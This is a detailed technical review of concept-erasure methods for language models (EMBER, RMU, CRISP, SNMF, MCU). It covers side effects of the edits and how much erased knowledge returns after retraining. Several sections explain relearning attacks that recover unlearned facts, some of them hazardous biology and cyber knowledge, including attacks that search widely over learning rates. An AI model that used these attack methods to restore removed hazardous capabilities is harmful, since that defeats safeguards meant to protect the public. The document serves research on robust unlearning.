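Erasing Harry Potter changes the row for "Harry", which the model also uses for princes, magicians and anyone else with the name. Suslik and colleagues tested this kind of damage with a separate experiment. For each edited token, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) wrote a one-sentence prompt that used the token in a context unrelated to the concept. The original and erased models both answered, and the same Gemini model put the erased model's answer into one of three categories:

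- *Consistent* answers give essentially the same information as the original model. A word repeated once or twice doesn't count against them.
- *Semantic shifts* are readable but lose or change the information, and they include refusals and requests for clarification.
- *Incoherent* answers are broken, empty or so repetitive that they have no real content.

After SNMF and EMBER had erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still identified Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex, but it requested more context when asked for the main character in Harry Potter. Suslik and colleagues see this as evidence that the edit targets the concept and not the token. But the erased model could also have relied on the word "Prince", since attention carries information from "Prince" to "Harry" and few famous princes fit the prompt. Giving the same prompt to a model whose "Harry" row held only the mean embedding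 would show how much of the answer depends on that row.

Erasing Valentine's Day from Llama damaged its answers to related prompts to different degrees. The edited model described the scent of a rose normally. Asked to define romance, it described a style of music, whereas the original model had described an emotion. Asked to suggest a romantic film for the evening, it got stuck repeating itself.

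To find out which words suffer most, the researchers scored each token with TF-IDF, a standard measure of how typical a word is of a document:

$$\text{TF-IDF}(t)=\mathrm{tf}(t)\cdot\ln\frac{|D|}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}(t)$ is the token's share of all tokens on the concept's Wikipedia page, $|D|$ is the number of documents in a comparison collection, and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number of those documents that contain the token. The collection's 2,018 documents were 2,000 randomly chosen long Wikipedia articles and the pages for the 18 concepts. Tokens that led to incoherent answers had clearly higher scores than tokens that led to consistent ones. Suslik and colleagues conclude that the damage is mostly confined to words that belong to the concept.

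A high TF-IDF score doesn't mean that a word has no other use, because the score also rises with the word's frequency on the page. A token that makes up 1% of the page and appears in half of the collection scores 0.0069, while one that makes up 0.1% of the page and appears in only one document in 100 scores 0.0046. "Romantic" scores higher than "rose" for Valentine's Day, but people use it every day in conversations unrelated to the holiday.

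The choice of prompts also biases the results towards the conclusion. A token such as "Voldemort" has hardly any use outside Harry Potter, and some of the supposedly neutral prompts ask about the concept itself, including "Who is Voldemort?" and "What is the coronavirus?". Failing to answer these shows that the erasure worked, so it shouldn't count as damage. Because such prompts tend to go with the most distinctive tokens, they would produce a link between high scores and changed answers even if the edit were perfectly precise. Still, a model that loops or produces nonsense when a prompt contains a certain word is worse for users than one that says it doesn't recognise the word.

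Suslik and colleagues found the same link between high scores and incoherent answers for RMU, CRISP and SNMF used alone, none of which edit E. After RMU erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model got stuck in a loop when asked about Rowling. After CRISP erased gambling from Llama, the model became confused about the blackjack oak, a tree. This kind of damage therefore isn't unique to embedding edits, though the amount may differ between methods.

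Some failures look different when EMBER is used, as if the edited word were missing from the prompt. After CRISP and EMBER had erased Halloween from Gemma, the model was asked to explain the concept of a ghost and instead explained the word "a", starting with its use as a letter. After SNMF and EMBER had erased Harry Potter, it replied to "Who is Hermione?" that "Who is" is a very general question. This would be expected if a strong edit outweighs the rest of an embedding row, so that the model can no longer read it as a word. Losing the word is close to the goal for "Hermione", but not for "ghost", which has many uses outside Halloween.

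These examples were hand-picked, and others show less complete erasure. In one, a Gemma model had lost the facts about a character after erasure with RMU and EMBER but could still produce his name. When asked about the fragment "demort", it replied that "Mero" is a misspelling of "Lord Voldemort" and placed the character in a book called *The Return of the King*.

### Earlier embedding edits

Researchers had already edited word embeddings to change what image generators produce by default. *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) introduces EmbEdit, a method for models that use a text encoder to convert a prompt into vectors and then generate an image from them. EmbEdit trains only the embedding of the target word. To make a model draw polar bears when the prompt contains "bear", it adjusts the embedding of "bear" until the encoder's output for "bear" is similar to its output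 for "polar bear". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this changes 768 numbers, or 0.002% of the model.

The same approach also reduced gender bias, by moving the embedding of a profession towards a point where its encoded form is equally far from "female" and "male". On a scale where 0 means that half of the images show women and 1 means that all or none do, the average bias over six occupations fell from 0.598 to 0.121. The share of CEO images showing women rose from 5.6% to 39.6%. An unedited model scored 0.097 when each prompt specified a randomly chosen gender, so the edit worked almost as well as direct instructions.

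Side effects were larger when He and colleagues changed assumptions about objects, such as the default kind of bear. They tested specificity with prompts for related things that should stay the same, such as a wolf after an edit to "dog". On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the specificity score fell from 88.6% to 77.1%.

He and colleagues say their method has no side effects when the prompt doesn't contain the edited word, because the computation is then identical. That is true by construction, and it implies that the whole drop in specificity came from prompts that contained an edited word or part of one. In their example, changing "ice cream" to mean strawberry ice cream requires edits to both "ice" and "cream", and afterwards a bucket of ice also came out strawberry-coloured. They expect similar trouble with "ice hockey" and "face cream".

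Making all the edits in one model, instead of starting afresh each time, lowered specificity further, to 69.9%. When more words are edited, more prompts contain one. Suslik and colleagues erased only one concept at a time, but a developer who wanted to remove all 18 from Gemma would have to change many hundreds of embedding rows, and ordinary conversations would contain the edited tokens more often.

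Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, came closer to erasure. They worked with classifiers that read hospital notes and predict which of six groups of diagnoses apply to the patient, and their method, STEU, makes a classifier stop predicting one group. To choose which tokens to edit, it gives each one a score:

$$\text{score}(t)=\log_2\frac{P(t\mid\text{forget})}{P(t\mid\text{all})}\times\log\bigl(1+n_f(t)\bigr)$$

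The first factor measures how much more common the token is in notes with the unwanted diagnosis than in all notes. The second gives less weight to rare tokens, where $n_f(t)$ is the number of times the token occurs in notes with that diagnosis. STEU then trains the embeddings of the 256 highest-scoring tokens, along with the classifier's output layer. One part of the loss pushes the prediction for the unwanted group towards zero, and the other keeps the remaining predictions close to their original values.

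Ait Hou and colleagues measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. On notes from the MIMIC-IV hospital database, the original classifier had an F1 of 0.469 for the unwanted group. Training only the embeddings lowered it to 0.276. Editing 512 or 1,024 tokens instead of 256 gave almost the same figure, so the number of tokens wasn't the limit. Training the output layer as well lowered F1 to 0.0004, although that layer has only 4,614 parameters, compared with 196,608 in the edited embeddings.

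They conclude that much of the signal for a diagnosis lies in a small set of token embeddings. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never trained the output layer alone. The classifier computes a separate score for each diagnosis, roughly

$$z_c=w_c\cdot h+b_c$$

where $h$ is the vector that represents the note, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ belong to diagnosis $c$. Making $b_c$ very negative for the unwanted group would stop the classifier from ever predicting it, and the other five scores would stay exactly the same. Changing a single number could therefore bring F1 to zero without touching an embedding. The results also come from single runs, and two of the paper's tables give different scores for what appears to be the same experiment (0.477 and 0.504 for the average F1 on the other diagnoses).

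A text generator has no number like that to change, because the tokens that express facts about Harry Potter also express everything else. The model still has to write "James", or the letter A in a multiple-choice answer, in other contexts. It must also produce readable text after reading an edited word, whereas a classifier only has to choose from a fixed list. Ait Hou and colleagues say that STEU doesn't directly extend to text generation, where changes to embeddings could make the writing less fluent. The relevant result for a language model is therefore the F1 of 0.276 from the embeddings alone, which, like EMBER's scores, is a large reduction but well short of erasure.

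## How much of the concept returns after further training

Suslik and colleagues measured all the concept accuracies reported so far immediately after the edit. But anyone with an open model's weights can train the model further, which may bring back knowledge that the edit only suppressed.

### The original test

Earlier researchers had measured how quickly a model relearned the facts it was supposed to have forgotten. But training on those facts also teaches them, so fast relearning could be recall or ordinary learning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a test that separates the two.

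They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer (1948) if the final weights would have looked no different in a world where the answer was 1949. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

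Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, apply the unlearning method to all of them, and split them at random into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$. The attacker trains the unlearned model on $T$ and then tests it on $V$. Since the facts in $V$ can't be inferred from $T$, any that the model recovers must have remained in its weights. The attack succeeds when unlearning has given the model a general tendency not to output the facts, which training on $T$ can reverse for both sets.

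Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three collections of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge with overlapping questions removed. They tried RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers, and compared each unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model, retrained on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model, retrained on }T}$$

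The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning did little harm to other knowledge. Further training recovered most of the forgotten years even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%.

Two controls with made-up birthdays support this reasoning. In the first, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the test set after retraining, so the training set revealed little about the test answers. In the second, the researchers deliberately left the facts in the weights by training only the first half of a model's layers to teach the birthdays and only the second half to unlearn them. Accuracy on those birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining.

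A low score after retraining is harder to interpret than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on the facts in $T$ might not recover those in $V$, and the attack would miss knowledge that was still there. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this, and say the test is stricter than earlier ones but doesn't guarantee that the knowledge was removed.

### The version for whole concepts

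Suslik and colleagues apply the idea to prose about a concept instead of a list of facts. Their retraining text follows a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who combined the concept's Wikipedia article, articles on related concepts, and a long encyclopedia-style text written by GPT-4o. They then deleted sentences that might give away an answer to a test question. One filter converts each sentence and each answer into a vector and drops the sentence if its cosine similarity with any answer is 0.34 or more. Another uses a RoBERTa model trained for question answering.

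Suslik and colleagues train all the weights of the erased model on this text, with a learning rate of 0.00005, batches of eight and two passes through the data. They describe the text as a small set of paragraphs, but do not report how many paragraphs it contains or which optimiser they used.

Facts about one concept are rarely independent, so this test separates recovery from new learning less cleanly than the original did. For example, a paragraph that mentions Harry Potter's mother Lily and his godfather Sirius doesn't state his middle name, but it could help a model rule out two wrong options in a question about it. Some of the accuracy that returns may therefore be new learning. Measuring how much would require a model that had never known the concept, as in the birthday control, but any ordinary pretrained model has been trained on text about Harry Potter. The paper's text and tables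 also give no score for an unedited model after the same retraining, so readers can't calculate a proper recovery rate from them.

These problems affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods, because every erased model for a given concept trains on the same text.

The attack is otherwise milder than Deeb and Roger's original. Suslik and colleagues used one learning rate and retrained on prose. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, trained for six passes, and kept the best result. They also retrained on multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test.

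### Accuracy after retraining

The next table gives multiple-choice concept accuracy averaged over all 18 concepts. Suslik and colleagues report the scores before and after retraining. The last two columns are calculated. The relearning gap is the score after retraining minus the score before it, and the share regained is that gap divided by the accuracy lost to erasure. For example, Llama scored 84.4% before any edit, 22.8% after erasure with RMU, and 70% after retraining. The gap is about 47 points, and the share regained is 47.2 / (84.4 − 22.8), or 77%.

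| Model and method | After erasure | After retraining | Gap, in points | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 13 | 42% |
| Gemma, RMU + EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 17 | 39% |
| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 22 | 55% |
| Gemma, CRISP + EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 13 | 29% |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 47 | 77% |
| Llama, RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 25 | 40% |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 39 | 82% |
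| Llama, CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 25 | 44% |
| Llama, SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 6 | 11% |

RMU on Llama is the clearest case. The erased model scored slightly below chance with or without EMBER, so testing the two versions only straight after erasure would have made them look equally good. After retraining, their scores were 23 points apart. Because they started from practically the same score, the gap can't be due to one version having erased more on this test.

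The results for RMU on Gemma look quite different. Adding EMBER lowered the final accuracy from 56% to 47%, but it lowered the starting accuracy by more (13.5 points), so the gap between the two grew from about 13 points to 17. The share regained hardly changed. EMBER therefore made RMU's erasure on Gemma deeper, but not clearly more durable.

The gap can mislead if read alone, because an edit that erased nothing would leave the model nothing to regain and so have a gap of about zero. But the final accuracy combines how much a method erased with how much came back. A developer worried about attackers should probably care most about the final accuracy, which measures the knowledge an attacker ends up with. The share regained is more useful for judging whether an erasure was shallow.

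### The repeat on five concepts

Suslik and colleagues also give retraining scores for EMBER alone and SNMF alone in the five-seed repeat, which covered Baseball, the culture of Greece, Gambling, Harry Potter and COVID-19. The table gives average accuracy before and after retraining, with the difference in brackets.

| Method | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 52.1 → 57.4 (5.3) | 40.8 → 52.6 (11.8) |
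| SNMF | 48.1 → 54.1 (6.0) | 45.0 → 54.2 (9.2) |
| SNMF + EMBER | 40.1 → 47.0 (6.9) | 31.9 → 40.8 (8.9) |
| CRISP | 39.4 → 62.6 (23.2) | 32.6 → 74.2 (41.6) |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 → 47.5 (20.6) | 26.1 → 50.2 (24.1) |
| RMU | 44.8 → 58.9 (14.1) | 23.0 → 67.9 (44.9) |
| RMU + EMBER | 31.8 → 51.8 (20.0) | 22.7 → 44.8 (22.1) |

Adding EMBER lowered the final accuracy in all six comparisons, by 7 to 24 points. The retrained scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 5.4 points across seeds, so the large reductions on Llama are well above the variation between seeds. But the gap shrank substantially only for RMU and CRISP on Llama. For RMU on Gemma it grew again, and for CRISP on Gemma it shrank by less than 3 points, compared with 9 in the main experiment. The evidence that EMBER makes erasure more durable is therefore much stronger for Llama than for Gemma.

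EMBER alone has the smallest gap on Gemma, partly because it erases less to begin with. Its final accuracy, 57.4%, is about the same as RMU's. On Llama, EMBER looks worse than RMU straight after erasure, with accuracy 18 points higher, but it holds up better, with accuracy 15 points lower after retraining.

SNMF doesn't fit well with the idea that the concept returns because E still contains it. SNMF edits only the MLP layers, yet its gaps are about as small as EMBER's, so leaving E untouched evidently doesn't guarantee a large recovery. Adding EMBER to SNMF lowered the accuracy before and after retraining by similar amounts, so the gap barely changed on either model.

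Suslik and colleagues infer that methods which first locate a concept in the weights and then edit it are inherently more resistant than methods that rely on further training. That fits RMU, CRISP, SNMF and EMBER, but earlier results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues count against such a general rule. They retrained models after erasing 11 concepts and tested them on open-ended questions, with each score expressed as a percentage of the model's original accuracy. These are some of their results for Llama:

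| Method | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| MEMIT | 24.5% | 100.8% |
| PISCES | 7.7% | 65.4% |

PISCES, which leaves E unchanged, kept more of its effect than RMU did. But MEMIT also locates and edits weights directly, and its erasure disappeared completely. Editing the weights directly may help, but it isn't sufficient. (The percentages aren't comparable with the EMBER scores, which come from multiple-choice questions and have a floor of about 25%.)

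### What the 50% figure compares

According to the abstract of the EMBER paper, the method reduces regained accuracy by up to 50%. This figure is based on Llama, which scored 35% after SNMF, EMBER and retraining, compared with 70% after RMU and retraining.

Both numbers are the model's total accuracy after retraining, including the accuracy it never lost. If "regained" means only the points that came back, the comparison is 6 points against 47, a reduction of 87%, so the headline figure understates the difference between these two methods.

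This comparison overstates EMBER's own contribution, however, because it also replaces RMU with SNMF. In the five-concept repeat, Llama's final accuracy was 67.9% with RMU, 54.2% with SNMF, and 40.8% with SNMF and EMBER together. Replacing RMU with SNMF therefore accounts for 13.7 points of the drop, and adding EMBER accounts for the other 13.4. In the main experiment, adding EMBER to an unchanged MLP method (RMU or CRISP) lowers final accuracy by about a third on Llama, and by 16% and 24% on Gemma.

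### Sharpness-aware minimisation

There is another way to make erasure more durable, which is to change how the unlearning method trains. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss $L(w)$. If the loss rises steeply around those weights, a small amount of further training may be enough to undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Fan and colleagues applied to this problem in 2025, looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

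$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L(w+\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small change to the weights and $\rho$ is the largest change considered. The erased model should then sit in a broad, flat region that retraining takes longer to leave.

Suslik and colleagues applied this to the part of the loss that makes RMU and CRISP forget, with $\rho = 0.01$. It didn't help, as accuracy after retraining was within about one point of the ordinary versions on both models. They attribute this to how little of the model the two methods can change, since RMU updates a few consecutive layers and CRISP trains a small adapter. According to Fan and colleagues' analysis, the benefit grows with the number of weights that unlearning can modify.

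The explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested directly by letting RMU update every layer, with and without sharpness-aware minimisation. For now, the result gives reason to expect little benefit from the technique with these two methods, but it is weak evidence about methods that train the whole model.

### Attacks and controls without results

Suslik and colleagues say that recovery had converged by the second pass, based on curves for RMU, CRISP and their variants on Gemma, but the largest recoveries were on Llama. Even a flat curve only shows that recovery has levelled off at one learning rate. Deeb and Roger retrained a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and numbers of passes, they raised its accuracy to that of the original model after fine-tuning. A patient attacker would run the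 same kind of search against EMBER.

The EMBER experiments don't include such a search, longer or larger retraining runs, or any model above 8 billion parameters. The final 35% for SNMF with EMBER therefore measures how much one fairly mild attack recovers, and a stronger one could well recover more. The paper's text and tables give relearning scores only for multiple-choice questions, although the researchers also retested the models on open-ended ones.

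Suslik and colleagues report no retraining scores for the mean-embedding and random-noise controls, and these are the most useful missing numbers. They presumably retrained both, because their protocol includes a retraining pass for every method's final settings and lists both controls among the methods. If retraining easily restored the concept after the control edits, the direction that EMBER subtracts would probably matter for durability. If it didn't, almost any strong damage to the embedding rows for "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" might slow relearning as well as EMBER does.

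## Why an embedding edit might make relearning harder

With EMBER added, Llama regained much less of an erased concept, but the experiments don't show why. Suslik and colleagues propose that an untouched embedding table helps a model rebuild the concept, and that direct edits to the weights resist retraining better than edits made by training. At least three other explanations don't appear in their paper but follow from how language models and optimisers work. The later layers may keep the facts and lose only the signal that retrieves them. Retraining may take steps too small to undo such a large edit. Or the edit may damage word embeddings so badly that the model can't read the questions.

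### A remnant in the embeddings

Shared directions in E may explain how leaving it untouched would help a model relearn a concept, though Suslik and colleagues don't spell out a mechanism. After an MLP-only erasure, the rows for "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "wand" still share a direction. If retraining teaches a layer to respond to that direction in sentences about Hogwarts, the same change affects how the layer processes the other two words. Each retraining paragraph then helps restore knowledge about words it doesn't contain.

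If so, any method that doesn't edit E should lose much of its effect in retraining. RMU and CRISP on Llama fit this prediction, but SNMF doesn't, because its relearning gap is small. The hypothesis could still hold if SNMF disables the neurons that respond to the shared direction, but then an intact E would matter only when those neurons are intact too.

Speech recognition offers some support by analogy. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes models that were trained on German for 8,400 updates and then switched to French. When the researchers trained them on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it. This advantage shrank most when the researchers removed the earliest layers, so the first stages of a network can hold a trace that speeds up relearning. But those layers process sound, whereas a token embedding is a lookup table, and nobody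 had tried to erase the German.

The mean-embedding control could test the hypothesis, because it leaves nothing specific to the concept in the edited rows. If a remnant of the concept in E speeds up relearning, this control should slow relearning at least as much as EMBER does when each is combined with the same MLP edit.

### Facts without a signal

An embedding edit changes only E, so it can't delete anything in the other weights. After EMBER alone, the MLP and attention layers still contain whatever they stored about Harry Potter, and restoring a few dozen original rows of E would recover the original model exactly. The edit may just keep those layers from receiving the pattern that retrieves the facts. When EMBER is combined with RMU or SNMF, the other method may have removed some of the facts itself.

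If this explanation is right, facts should return together once the row for "Hogwarts" works again, including facts about the school that were not in the retraining text. Something similar happened in the Eiffel Tower experiment by Sastre and Rosá, where training a single new embedding gave Llama access to facts already stored in its frozen layers.

A lost signal alone, though, would suggest fast relearning, because training could restore the signal by repairing a few dozen embedding rows. But Llama regained only about 12 points after EMBER alone. Either something keeps training from repairing the rows, or the explanation fails.

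One could test this directly by freezing every weight except the edited rows, training those rows at a high learning rate on half of the facts about the concept, and testing the model on the other half. The model should recover both halves if the later layers hold the facts, but it should mostly fail to recover the untrained half if E held them.

The speed of relearning can also help distinguish suppression from loss, but only when compared with that of a model that never learned the concept. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar with several levels of rules and then lost some of the rules through fine-tuning. Early in the fine-tuning, the network's output no longer followed the deleted rules, but it could relearn most levels much faster than an untrained network could learn them. Later, after its internal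 representations of the rules had disappeared, it relearned several levels more slowly than an untrained network. Suslik and colleagues compare EMBER only with other erasure methods. Comparing an edited model with one that never learned the concept would show whether EMBER leaves any head start in relearning.

### An edit too large to undo

Training can restore an edited row only by moving it, and it may not be able to move it far enough. In Llama, which has separate input and output tables, the row for "Hogwarts" gets a gradient only when "Hogwarts" occurs in the training text. The optimiser then limits the size of each step. Adam, the usual choice for language models, changes a weight by

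$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction is about 1 and the weight moves by $\eta$. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the weight moves less. A stronger gradient doesn't help, because it raises the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

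Suslik and colleagues don't name their optimiser, but it was probably Adam or something similar. Plain gradient descent at their learning rate of 0.00005 would probably change a model of this size very little, yet Llama regained 47 points after RMU. If each paragraph is one training example, two passes through $N$ paragraphs in batches of eight take $2N/8 = N/4$ steps. They don't report $N$, but 200 paragraphs would mean 50 steps. With Adam, a number in the row could move by about 50 × 0.00005 = 0.0025 over those steps.

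EMBER changes a typical number in the row by $\delta\mu_t r$, where $\mu_t$ is the relative size of the concept part and $r$ is the typical size of the numbers in the original row. The table assumes $\mu_t$ is 16%, the rough estimate for Gemma, and $r$ is 0.01, an illustrative value because the paper doesn't give row lengths.

| δ | Change to a typical number | Steps needed to undo it | Paragraphs needed |
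|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 160 | 640 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 6,400 | 25,600 |

A small retraining run could undo the whole edit at δ = 1, but a run of 50 steps could undo only about 3% of it at δ = 50. Partly undoing the edit wouldn't help much, because the model rescales the vector before using it. With these figures, a row that has moved halfway back still points mostly away from the concept, and the part of it unrelated to the concept is only about a quarter of the rescaled length.

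The table also assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the token appears in every batch and always gets the same gradient. If the token appears in only one batch out of $n$, the average gradient falls to $1/n$ of its full size, but the square root of the average squared gradient falls only to $1/\sqrt n$. The ratio of the two is $1/\sqrt n$, so the row moves an average of $\eta/\sqrt n$ per step. The row for a name that appears in every fourth batch therefore moves half as fast. Many training programs also lower the learning rate linearly to zero, which would halve the total distance again.

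Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step, makes almost no difference in AdamW, a version of Adam. Each step multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, 1,600 steps would shrink the row by less than 0.1%, without changing its direction. Older versions of Adam add the decay to the gradient. If a token is absent from the text, the decay is then its only gradient, and Adam scales it up to a full step. That would move the row's numbers towards zero by up to 0.00005 per step, which would weaken the edit without restoring the original values.

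Tying the tables would have a larger effect. The softmax scores every token at every position, so a shared row gets a gradient at every step, even when its token is absent. A rare token's row would therefore no longer move slowly because of its rarity. Adam would still limit each step to about $\eta$, so the limits in the table would still apply. Much of the gradient would train the row to predict "Hogwarts" as the next word, which wouldn't necessarily make it readable to later layers. If Gemma's two copies of the table stayed separate during retraining, its E behaved like Llama's.

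*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for ordinary weight matrices. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation of its input, so weights whose inputs are active only on the forgotten content hardly change when an attacker trains on other text. An embedding row is the extreme case, because its gradient from the input side is exactly zero when its token is absent from the text.

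An embedding edit could resist one kind of relearning attack. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten answers return when an attacker trains on sentences of the same form about different people or things, but not after training on the same topic in a different format. Training on other people and places wouldn't change the embedding row for "Hogwarts". But after RMU, Llama regained 47 points by training on prose about the same topic, even though the test was multiple choice, so sentence form can't be the only cause of recovery.

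Some indirect evidence suggests that an erasure can look durable if relearning is tested only at small learning rates. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports relearning attacks on several unlearning methods, using text about hazardous biology. Some methods delayed relearning, but only at smaller learning rates, and none prevented it when the researchers tried a wide enough range of rates.

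The curves from the EMBER experiments suggest that the embedding rows do not gradually return to their old values. If they did, accuracy should keep improving, but on Gemma it had levelled off by the second pass. However, a falling learning rate could produce the same flat curve.

A bigger problem is that retraining changes all the weights, so it doesn't have to undo the edit. Each neuron in Llama's first MLP layer takes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, which average roughly 0.8 in size after normalisation. If 50 steps move every weight by 0.0025 in the most useful direction, the neuron's response to the edited vector changes by up to 4,096 × 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 8. That is an upper limit, because updates for many tokens pull the same weights in different directions, but even a fraction could switch a neuron on or off. Later layers can therefore learn to respond to the new vector while the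 embedding row hardly changes. This may be how some of the concept returns after EMBER.

Repeating the retraining run with the edited rows frozen, and again with those rows trained at 100 times the normal learning rate, would show how much the step size matters. If small steps are the main obstacle to relearning, freezing the rows should make hardly any difference, and the higher rate should bring back much more of the concept.

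### Direct edits and trained edits

If direct edits resist retraining better than edits made by training, EMBER helps because it changes the weights directly, not because it changes the embeddings in particular. Direct edits may be more resistant because training can reach its goal by merely hiding the concept, whereas a direct edit rewrites the chosen rows or neurons even when a smaller change would lower the test score.

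The small relearning gaps of SNMF alone are the best evidence for this. MEMIT is the main counterexample, because it is also a direct edit and its erasure disappeared completely.

Chen and colleagues compared methods in more detail. They erased facts about invented people from two small Llama models, retrained the models on a mixture of forgotten and retained text, and measured how much of the forgotten text the models could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the smaller model, retraining raised the score by 0.11 after selective pruning, which sets weights to zero without training, and by 0.21 after negative preference optimisation, a training method. On the larger model, pruning did worse than negative preference optimisation, with a rise of 0.26 compared with 0.20. RMU did worst on both models, with rises of 0.64 on the smaller and 0.70 on the larger.

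Some trained edits also hold up well. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop producing toxic text. They attached a small network that uses the model's internal vectors to classify each token as part of a toxic or a harmless continuation, and trained the language model to make this classification impossible. They then attacked the edited GPT-2 small by training it on ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, and report that their method resisted better than the output-based and representation-based methods they compared. Toxicity is a behaviour rather than a body of facts, so the result may not carry over to Harry Potter.

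The EMBER experiments include direct edits to E and both direct and trained edits to MLP layers, but no trained edit to E. A further test could train only the rows that EMBER edits, until the model reached the same concept accuracy with a change of the same size, so that only the editing method differed. If the model then relearned the concept much faster than it does after EMBER's edit, the editing method itself would affect how hard relearning is.

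### Dominant and minor components

A rival explanation is that the difficulty of relearning depends on which parts of the model's internal vectors an edit changes. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on text it was supposed to forget. They analyzed these outputs with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. The first few directions, which they call dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, and the rest were minor.

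For each component $v_k$ they measured how much of the change retraining reversed:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

Here $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the vectors before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. A recovery ratio of 1 means that retraining has completely undone the change. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and their recovery ratios were often above 90%, much higher than those of the minor components.

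Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training in which

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second. The reason, in their account, is that dominant components carry what many texts have in common, so every training example pushes them the same way. Minor components differ from text to text, and the pushes cancel out.

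Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average vector and the top components before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to change something else. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack, using 80% of the facts for retraining and 20% for the test. The attack ran for 100 passes on the hazardous-knowledge sets and 30 on the years of events, and they kept the best smoothed accuracy, so it was much harsher than the two passes in the EMBER experiments. These are accuracies before and after the attack:

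| Method | Cyber | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MLP Breaking trains the MLP outputs to be perpendicular to the original outputs. CIR, a 2025 technique by Sondej and Yang, removes dominant components from the gradients. The last row is strong evidence against a simple rule that trained edits get reversed, since a model with a trained edit to its MLP layers regained only 4 to 6 points under a heavy attack.

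On the cyber questions, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack by 18.6 points, and MCU lowered it by another 5.6. The held-out fifth of that set has only about 41 questions, so a 5.6-point difference is weak evidence by itself. But when Xiao and colleagues compared versions with almost the same accuracy before the attack, MCU still lowered accuracy after it from 38.9% to 32.6% on cyber and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. When they removed middle-ranked or random components instead of the top ones, cyber accuracy after the attack was 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively. MCU also reduced the relearning gap on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

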